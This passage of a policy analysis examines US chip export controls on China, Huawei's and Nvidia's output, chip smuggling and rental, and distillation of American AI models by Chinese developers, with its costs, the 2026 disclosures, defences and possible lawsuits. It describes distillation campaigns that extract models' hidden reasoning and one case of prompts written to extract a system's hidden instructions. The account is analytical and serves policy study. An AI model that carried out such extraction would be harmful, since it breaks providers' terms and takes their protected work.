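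Comparing one building in each country could mislead, but production figures show an even wider gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, 1.5 million against 5.9 million, and each is much slower. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which is four years older.

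| | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.1 million |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |

The ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's shows how little Huawei could do to replace Nvidia if Chinese companies lost all access to American chips. It is not the ratio of Chinese to American compute, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and both countries have other chip designers.

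The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on that stockpile or on smuggled memory. Another half use slower memory, and only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China.

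Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied only on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, so Huawei's real output will probably be higher. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as China could supply itself in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

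Forecasts of Chinese production have been wrong. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a US government estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI puts the actual number at 800,000. Foreign parts probably explain much of the difference. The committee says TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as its own and diverted them to Huawei. TSMC has since faced a possible penalty of $1 billion.

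China has no comparable shortage of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data-centre capacity of all kinds, compared with 56 in the United States. China could therefore quickly put many more chips to use if it had them.

### Whether Chinese chips can train frontier models

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips on one fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72, and a new Huawei system is meant to join 8,192. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that this is the main reason to distrust comparisons between single chips. Epoch AI agrees that Huawei competes best on large systems, but notes that chips at opposite ends of the new system cannot exchange data as freely as chips in an Nvidia rack.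 The software has to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips, which suits some models better than others.

DeepSeek's experience shows how much the software matters. The company tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as full of bugs, badly documented and unstable.

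That failure may not be a good guide to 2027. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and that developers have begun using them for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*).

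Counted as half an H100 each, DeepSeek's chips would add about as much computing power as Horinger has now. They would also use up half of the roughly 320,000 chips of that type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei can therefore equip one ambitious developer but would have trouble equipping several. In September, it shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeded its supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

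### Rented and smuggled chips

Until November 2026, the easiest way for Chinese developers to get around the controls was to rent chips abroad. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. ByteDance's 36,000 chips in Malaysia, part of a project worth more than $2.5 billion, would amount to about 90,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's flagship site. They come from a single rental arrangement, which broke no American rule at the time.

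Some of the smuggling cases are large. In a Los Angeles case involving 21 shipments, prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals in August 2025 with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through a front company, ALX Solutions. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the customers named in the paperwork. Singapore's police had arrested nine people that February, and prosecutors charged three of them.

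In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They alleged that an intermediary in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China in a few weeks of 2025. They did not charge Super Micro itself. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign of diverted chips.

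If the $510 million had all been spent on Nvidia's B300 chips, at about $40,000 each, it would have bought fewer than 13,000 of them, or some 32,000 H100-equivalents. That would be valuable to one developer, but it is about a third of what ByteDance was reportedly renting. Prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, so the true total is higher, perhaps much higher.

On balance, the second premise is sound for the next few years, as long as the United States enforces the remote access rule. Without that rule, Chinese companies could lawfully rent as much American compute as they could afford.

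### How much time the controls gain

The Business Times cites people familiar with Moonshot, a Chinese developer, who say the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This is the most direct estimate of how much overseas compute matters, since Moonshot knows its own plans better than outside analysts do. But the sources are anonymous, and Moonshot may keep some of that compute, because BIS can still grant licences and the rule does not cover smaller clusters.

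If the interval between Kimi models grew from six months to twelve, and each new model still came equally close to the best American model of its day, Moonshot's average lag would grow by three months, not six. This is because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. The lag would grow much more if Moonshot needed twelve months to make the same advance that it used to make in six, because it would then fall another six months behind with every release.

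Chinese developers will also adapt. Z.AI's next flagship is already late, but in November the company released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, a shortage of chips has led Z.AI to a technique that saves compute. Once such techniques are public, American companies can use them too, and they have more chips to use them on.

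The value of a few months' lead depends on what happens during that time. One benefit is that people who defend computer networks get a head start. The lead may also come to matter more. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If so, models six months apart would differ more in capability than they do today. However, faster progress in algorithms would also help followers catch up with less compute, and nobody can yet tell which effect will be larger.

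The advantage may also be temporary. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. A commenter in the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after that, once it can make its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and American data centres run short of power. On that view, the controls are most useful if powerful AI arrives before about 2030. If it arrives much later, the controls will have given China years of incentive to build a chip industry that makes them ineffective.

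### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls harm the United States by giving Huawei a captive market. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for its software, CUDA, which makes it hard for them to switch to other chips. Sales in China also help pay for the research behind Nvidia's next chips. If Chinese developers have to use Huawei's chips instead, Huawei gets the revenue, and a second set of standards may emerge that the US government does not control.

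Epoch AI, which is otherwise pessimistic about Huawei, finds part of this argument credible. When developers push chips to their limits, they find software flaws that the chipmaker can fix and take into account when designing its next chip. Nvidia became dominant partly by working with American developers in this way. The controls now push Chinese developers to do the same kind of work on Huawei's Ascend chips, and they may share more of what they learn, since many of them already publish their models. This process is only beginning, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can.

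In the quarter that ended in July 2025, after the US government restricted the H20 chip, Nvidia sold no H20s in China and its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing was nevertheless $33.8 billion, up 50% on the year before. The loss was hardly large enough to threaten Nvidia's research.

Chinese policy weakens Huang's argument further. Beijing has wanted its own chip industry since at least 2015, seven years before the first broad American controls on AI chips. Officials treat imports as a temporary step toward that goal. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better", according to the House committee. After the January 2026 licensing rule, Beijing approved purchases of H200 chips by Alibaba, Tencent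 and ByteDance, and some reports put the likely total above 400,000. That many chips would provide almost half as much computing power as Huawei's output for the year.

Most of those sales have not happened. Nvidia has said that the H200 licences granted in May have attracted little interest, according to Roll Call, and Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even where licences exist. This suggests that Washington cannot restore American dominance of the Chinese market just by allowing sales, because Chinese officials also decide how much their companies buy. It also means that the present limits cost Nvidia less than they seem to, since Beijing might limit purchases even if Washington removed its restrictions.

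The two sides also disagree about the effects of large sales. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The House committee adds that each H200 uses memory and factory capacity that American buyers need. The January rule's conditions protect those buyers but do not address the help the chips would give Chinese developers.

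For now, the benefits of the controls appear to outweigh the drawbacks. Huawei cannot meet demand in China, let alone take Nvidia's customers abroad, and no realistic amount of feedback from Chinese customers will fix its memory shortage by 2028. Huang's warning is more plausible for the 2030s. It also applies more to weak chips than to powerful ones, because banning a chip that adds little to Chinese capability still sends its buyers to Huawei.

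### What would show that the controls had failed

Chinese models can be close to American ones in quality even if their developers have far less compute, as the calculation for a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips shows. Chinese developers can also learn from published research and from American models' answers, however well the chip controls work. Critics of the controls often point to the small gap between Chinese and American models. As early as 2025, a Huawei executive claimed that domestic chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions and that Chinese models rivalled American ones.

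Supporters of the controls face a similar difficulty, because a large gap in compute does not prove that the controls caused it. The same commenter who expects China to do better after 2030 estimates that American companies were investing four to five times as much as their Chinese counterparts in 2025, so they would have had more chips even without the controls. The fairest test is whether China has less compute than its companies are willing to pay for, and Huawei's decision to keep its chips in China suggests that it does.

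Several developments would be better evidence of failure than another good score on a test:

- Huawei's output keeps rising quickly after its foreign memory runs out, well beyond Epoch AI's forecasts.
- A leading Chinese developer trains its flagship model entirely on domestic chips, at about the same cost and speed as on Nvidia's.
- Huawei resumes large sales abroad while Chinese developers still have all the chips they want.
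- Chinese companies continue to obtain American computing power on a large scale through smuggling, unlicensed rentals or groups of small data centres.

Moonshot's release dates will provide another test. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so a successor on the usual schedule would come out around January 2027. Moonshot could have trained much of that model before the remote access rule took effect, so the next release, due in mid-2027, will be more informative. If Moonshot trains that model without large amounts of rented or smuggled American compute, releases it on time, and comes as close to the American frontier as it did with K3, then it needed that compute much less than it expected.

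## Distillation: training a model on a rival's answers

Chip controls do not directly stop distillation, which American security agencies consider the core of Chinese AI development. Several researchers who train models themselves think distillation helps much less. Blocking it could slow Chinese developers as much as another round of chip rules if the agencies are right, but would cause them some delay and expense if the researchers are.

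### From a question to a trained model

The developer writes prompts in a subject where its model is weak, such as repairing large programs. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. It then throws out duplicates and mistakes. With code, it can run each program and keep only those that work. CNAS notes that developers also use the teacher to clean data, including data from other sources.

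In the next step, supervised fine-tuning, the developer's own model (the student) learns to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token. The loss approaches zero as the student's probability of reproducing the teacher's answer approaches one.

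Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Commercial APIs do not reveal those probabilities, so a rival can only train on the finished text.

The most useful text for distillation is often the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. American developers usually hide this reasoning and show customers a summary at most. OpenAI tested how much the hidden reasoning matters by training student models on coding and defensive security tasks. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that students trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

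After fine-tuning, the student goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and gets a reward for good solutions. A program can check a sum, but it takes a capable grader to judge whether the student has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language. A developer can also use the teacher for this grading.

### How distillation differs from theft, scraping and testing

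Distillation gives a developer a student model with some of the teacher's abilities in the subjects the prompts covered, whereas stealing the teacher's weights would give it the whole model.

A company that scrapes the web may also collect a rival's answers, because users post them, but it cannot choose the questions. A company that benchmarks a rival's model chooses the questions, but it uses the answers to score that model and doesn't train on them. A provider may find it hard to tell a few thousand test questions from a small distillation project.

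Much distillation is permitted. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models. Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. The dispute with China is about distillation that breaks a provider's terms, and breaking those terms is not always illegal.

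### What the data costs

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company reported that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An exchange is a prompt and its answer. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each, which makes 160 to 400 billion tokens in total. At the prices that Fortune listed in July 2026, that much output would cost:

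| Model | Price per million output tokens | 160 billion tokens | 400 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | $50 | $8 million | $20 million |
| Kimi K3 | $15 | $2.4 million | $6 million |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $0.7 million | $1.8 million |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | $0.14 million | $0.35 million |

The three companies probably paid less than the figures for Fable, because Fable did not exist yet and some of the tokens were prompts, which cost less than answers.

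Human experts would charge far more for the same work. Lambert puts a typical fine-tuning dataset at around a million prompts. At Fable's price, a million answers of 25,000 tokens each would cost $1.25 million. Experts charging $100 an hour would cost $100 million even if they spent only an hour on each answer, and nobody can write 25,000 tokens, roughly 19,000 words, in an hour. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at the American company Zyphra, gives this cost difference as the likely reason Chinese developers prefer models to people, and adds that Zyphra does the same.

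A developer could also have its own model write the training data, which would be cheaper still. But it would have to discard more wrong answers, and it might have no correct ones for the hardest problems.

*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares the cost of distillation with the more than $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent on research compute since 2024. Even if distillation cost $20 million, that would be about 0.1% of their spending. The comparison exaggerates the savings, though, because a distiller who has the answers still has to build a model that can learn from them.

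### What still takes chips

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extracting capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. The fine-tuning itself requires few. A common estimate of the operations needed is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens.

Training a student model that uses 50 billion parameters per token on one pass through 400 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly 0.1% of the 10^26 operations that Anthropic gave as a ceiling for most of its 2026 models. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could do this in three and a half days. A rented cluster just under the November 2026 remote access threshold would take less than five days.

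The rest of the work needs many more chips. The developer has to pre-train a base model good enough to benefit from the answers. During reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert points out that generating those attempts takes most of the compute and that another model cannot supply them. The developer also has to run experiments to find out which data helps, since answers from some teachers make a student worse. Chip controls therefore limit a company's use of an American model's answers much more than its ability to collect them.

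### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic's February report broke the 16 million exchanges down by company. The last column applies Lambert's assumption about length:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, operating a computer, vision | 34–85 billion |
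| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–3.8 billion |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria and answer political questions in ways that would be safe under Chinese censorship.

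CNAS argues that even a third of the total would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the dataset used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. But the companies' shares were far from equal. MiniMax's was 20 to 50 times as large as R1's dataset, while DeepSeek's was smaller than that dataset. Lambert expected DeepSeek's exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

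Google disclosed a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, but did not say who was behind it. According to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers, OpenAI alleged in a memo to the House Select Committee that DeepSeek had used automated queries to collect outputs from OpenAI's models.

The numbers had grown by September. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes an Alibaba operation of 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Anthropic also linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from better detection.

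OpenAI then disclosed that a campaign against its models' hidden reasoning had begun in early July, and attributed part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Outsiders cannot check most of these attributions, because only the companies have the records.

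The US government endorsed the accusations in September 2026, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and dates the campaigns to late 2024 or earlier. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

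### Whether distillation is the core of Chinese progress

The three agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and give no measurement of how much any model improved. CNAS similarly argues that well-run companies in a fierce market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not benefit them. That shows that the companies gain something, but not how much, because a dataset that costs a few million dollars would be worth buying even for a small improvement.

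The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so these models can only have helped with later versions of V3, after the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download. These details do not refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies compiled records of use without working out what each model contributed.

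CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer, who appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread. It adds that few companies in China sell expert-written training data, which suggests that developers get such data from models instead. Beren accepts that they do but doesn't expect them to stay dependent on models, since China has plenty of experts who could write the data if developers needed it.

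Lambert's main objection, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, is that a rival's answers mostly help at the start of post-training, when they give the student model its first examples of how to reason about a new kind of problem. The developer then has to produce more data, filter it and run a great deal of reinforcement learning before its model comes anywhere near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. As developers put more into reinforcement learning, distillation accounts for a smaller share of the final performance. Lambert also doubts that Chinese developers use the best American models as graders on a large scale, because that would cost too much and the grades would be unreliable.

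DeepSeek's report on R1 found that a small model can gain more from distillation than from reinforcement learning. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47% on a hard mathematics competition. Fine-tuning the model instead on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, brought it to 73% with much less computing. DeepSeek added that surpassing the teacher model might still require a better base model and more reinforcement learning.

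*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a distiller keeps training the student with reinforcement learning. Data that anyone can easily get from current APIs then improved the student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. OpenAI found that exact reasoning kept its advantage, but its students received only light reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. The 2026 paper's result partly supports Lambert, because later training made up for worse data, and it means that a distiller can benefit from fairly poor data.

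Neither experiment reproduces the training of a frontier model, and comparisons of finished models are inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering and science than in abstract puzzles. This may be because their developers copied the abilities that are easiest to copy or, as CNAS acknowledges, because they concentrated on skills that customers pay for.

Epoch AI describes training on rivals' outputs as a way to catch up rather than overtake. Lambert allows for exceptions, such as when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model once outperformed the larger Opus, probably because Anthropic had distilled it well from internal versions of Opus.

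On this evidence, distillation is an important shortcut, but calling it "core" overstates its role. Copied text cannot replace pre-training and reinforcement learning, which both take far more compute than fine-tuning on a rival's answers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to rivals' answers would be a temporary setback, and a worse one for independent developers such as Moonshot than for technology groups such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

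### The dispute over Kimi K3

The agencies, like Kratsios before them, accuse Moonshot of extracting a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation. It also called distillation common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Distillation in general is common in both, but that does not answer the charge that Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms.

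Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because there was too little time. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards on 10 June, and Moonshot released K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July. Moonshot must have pre-trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter model well before the release, and fine-tuning normally comes before a long period of reinforcement learning.

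The timing does not rule out a smaller role for Fable. Fine-tuning can take only days, so Moonshot could have added a late round using Fable's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case up to August that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Still, Moonshot had much more time to use older Claude models, and Anthropic had already reported in February that Moonshot had millions of exchanges with Claude. K3 may therefore have gained a good deal from older Claude models but very little from Fable.

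### Whether the defences work

American developers have made distillation considerably harder since February, when Lambert wrote that fully restricting it seemed almost impossible. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, reported early evidence that new safeguards around Claude's reasoning had cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, the company also banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

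O'Shei reports that OpenAI's own testers extracted hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. Both companies were measuring attacks they knew about, so a new method could succeed more often.

A large cut in the data may not reduce its usefulness as much. If safeguards had removed 90% of the 160 to 400 billion tokens from the February campaigns, 16 to 40 billion would have remained, several times the size of R1's fine-tuning dataset. Removing 99% would have left 1.6 to 4 billion, fewer than in R1's dataset. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence probably fails if it still lets a distiller reconstruct roughly how the teacher reasoned. They think defences that examine many requests together could work better than checks on single answers.

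The defences can also harm honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. The three agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

The best evidence that the defences matter comes from Chinese release schedules. Z.AI planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but the release was delayed. One of the two people cited by The Business Times blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same person expected the remote access rule to push the release into early 2027 or later, but that rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain why a model due that month was unfinished. A single anonymous source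 is not enough to establish how much of the delay came from safeguards rather than ordinary engineering problems.

According to Constantin, a person familiar with Moonshot likewise said the safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases are good enough to replace those from OpenAI and Anthropic. When one developer defends its models, distillers can thus switch to a competitor's, which is one reason American companies want to share information about these campaigns.

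Even if every American developer had equally good defences, Chinese developers could learn from one another. Once one of them has distilled an American model and published the weights of its own model, the others can train on that model's answers. American developers cannot block those queries, because that model runs on other people's computers.

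## Suing or prosecuting a foreign developer that copies a model

An American developer that cannot block a distiller may still be able to sue it. Suppose a Chinese company pays a reseller to open accounts under false names with an American developer that does not serve China. The company collects a million of the model's answers through these accounts, trains its own model on them and publishes the weights. It has no assets in the United States.

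Real campaigns have been larger. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, Anthropic told American lawmakers in June 2026 that Alibaba had sent Claude more than 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 fake accounts. At that number of queries per account, collecting a million answers would take fewer than 900 accounts.

*US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that American officials say Chinese companies copied intellectual property in this way. Anthropic complained in February that they had violated its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). The difference matters in court because the owner of a property right can often enforce it against anyone who holds the copied thing, while a contract binds only the people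 who agreed to it. The claims that best fit the false accounts concern how the company got the answers, and they give the developer little power over the model the company built with them. The developer would probably lose the claims that could give it more power over that model.

### Breach of the terms of service

To win a contract claim, the developer must show that it had a valid agreement with the company and met its own obligations, and that the company broke the agreement and caused a loss. The breach is easy to show. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* notes that every major provider forbids customers to use its outputs to build competing models, and courts routinely enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button.

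If a reseller accepted the developer's terms on the company's instructions, a court can treat the reseller as the company's agent and hold the company to the terms. If the reseller collected the model's answers on its own initiative and sold them as a dataset, the company never accepted the terms. The developer could then sue the company for inducing the reseller to break its contract, but would have to prove that the company knew about the terms.

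The company might also argue that federal copyright law overrides the contract, because Congress has already decided what people may not copy. Courts disagree. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence against a man who resold telephone listings that copyright did not protect. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics because it was too similar to a copyright claim. A ban on building a competing model covers more than copying, so it would probably fare better than the terms in *Genius*.

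In at least one case, contract claims have also lasted longer in court than trade secret and copyright claims. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors, accused its rival Pathway Medical of logging in under a false medical identity and writing prompts to extract the system's hidden instructions. Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models* explains that OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims after Pathway challenged them, while its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss.

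The damages would be small. Courts try to put the developer in the position it would have been in if the company had kept its promise, but the company paid the developer for the answers. At Claude Fable's price, a million long answers would have brought in about $1.25 million. To recover more, the developer would have to prove that it lost customers to the company's model rather than to one of the many other cheap models.

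A developer's contract could state in advance the damages owed for a breach. The social network X, for example, demands $15,000 for every million posts that someone collects beyond its daily limit. Courts enforce such clauses only if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. The developer also could not use the contract against people who download the finished copy, since they never agreed to it.

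### Whether an answer can be a trade secret

Trade secret law offers larger damages and can reach people who have no contract with the owner. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft of trade secrets a crime. Under the civil act, the developer has to prove three things:

1. The information has economic value because other people do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means.
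2. The developer took reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. The company acquired it by improper means, or used or disclosed it knowing that someone had done so.

Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage. They do not include reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that a rival seems to be reverse engineering when it pays for access to a public model and studies its answers.

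The false accounts help the developer because misrepresentation is on the list of improper means. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* adds that the exception for reverse engineering protects people who own a product outright, whereas an API customer gets access only on stated conditions. But in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that reverse engineering remained a proper means under state law even though the software licence forbade it. Lying to get access is worse than breaking a licence, though, so the developer would have a fair chance of proving improper means.

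Proving secrecy is much harder. As Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, anyone with an account can get ordinary answers. A developer can hardly claim that text it sells to millions of people is secret, so it would have to argue that the secret is what produces the answers. Beck Reed Riden describes one theory in which the secret is everything the model learned in training, taken together. On this theory, distillation differs from ordinary reverse engineering because it targets the model's underlying reasoning instead of a finished product. But the law allows people to take apart a finished product, such as an engine, to learn why it works.

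The best precedent for the American developer is *Compulife Software v. Newman*. Compulife let the public look up life insurance quotes for free, one at a time, from a database it kept secret. A competitor had a hacker use a program to collect more than 43 million quotes. The federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled in 2020 that a defendant could misappropriate the database by taking enough quotes, even if no single quote was secret. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitor had done so. Scraping can therefore be an improper means of acquiring a trade secret even when each item is public.

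Sokhansanj considers *Compulife* the outer limit of the law and doubts that it covers distillation. The quotes scraped in that case were part of the secret database, so the competitor ended up with a partial copy of it. A million answers from a model contain none of its weights, and the model could produce countless others. The Chinese company has many samples of the model's behavior, which is closer to what a reverse engineer has.

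The claim would be stronger if the company had extracted the model's hidden reasoning. That reasoning is valuable, developers take measures to keep it from customers, and a distiller has to defeat those measures to get it. When Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026, there was no evidence that distillers were obtaining it, but OpenAI has since disclosed a campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning that began that month. A developer planning a test case should therefore look for a distiller that took hidden reasoning, even if the campaigns for ordinary answers are larger.

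Some litigators are more optimistic about current law. In Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), Ng argues that providers are "not powerless" even when their outputs are widely accessible. But IAPS wants Congress to amend the law to treat any foreign company the government identifies as a distiller as a participant in trade secret theft. That amendment would be unnecessary if courts were likely to reach the same result under current law. Sokhansanj warns that the amendment's definition would eventually spread to private lawsuits, giving developers a new property right that Congress never properly debated.

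The developer's location abroad is less of an obstacle than the requirement that the copied information be secret. The Economic Espionage Act covers conduct abroad if someone commits an act in furtherance of the offence in the United States, and using false accounts on American servers would probably qualify. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the appeals court in Chicago applied the same rule to civil suits. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had used secrets that engineers took from Motorola's office in Malaysia, and it marketed the resulting radios at American trade shows. The court let Motorola recover Hytera's profits from worldwide sales.

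### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Its main advantage for the developer is that the information does not have to be secret.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use for his work. The Court held that his improper purpose did not mean he had exceeded his authorised access. By the same reasoning, a customer who opens a genuine account and then distils the model breaks the terms of service but probably not the act.

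The false names strengthen the claim but do not settle it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the federal appeals court in New York upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a state website to extract protected records. Those defendants got past a check designed to keep them out, whereas the developer opened the reseller's accounts itself, although only because the reseller lied. The company could argue that deceiving the developer into granting access differs from breaking in.

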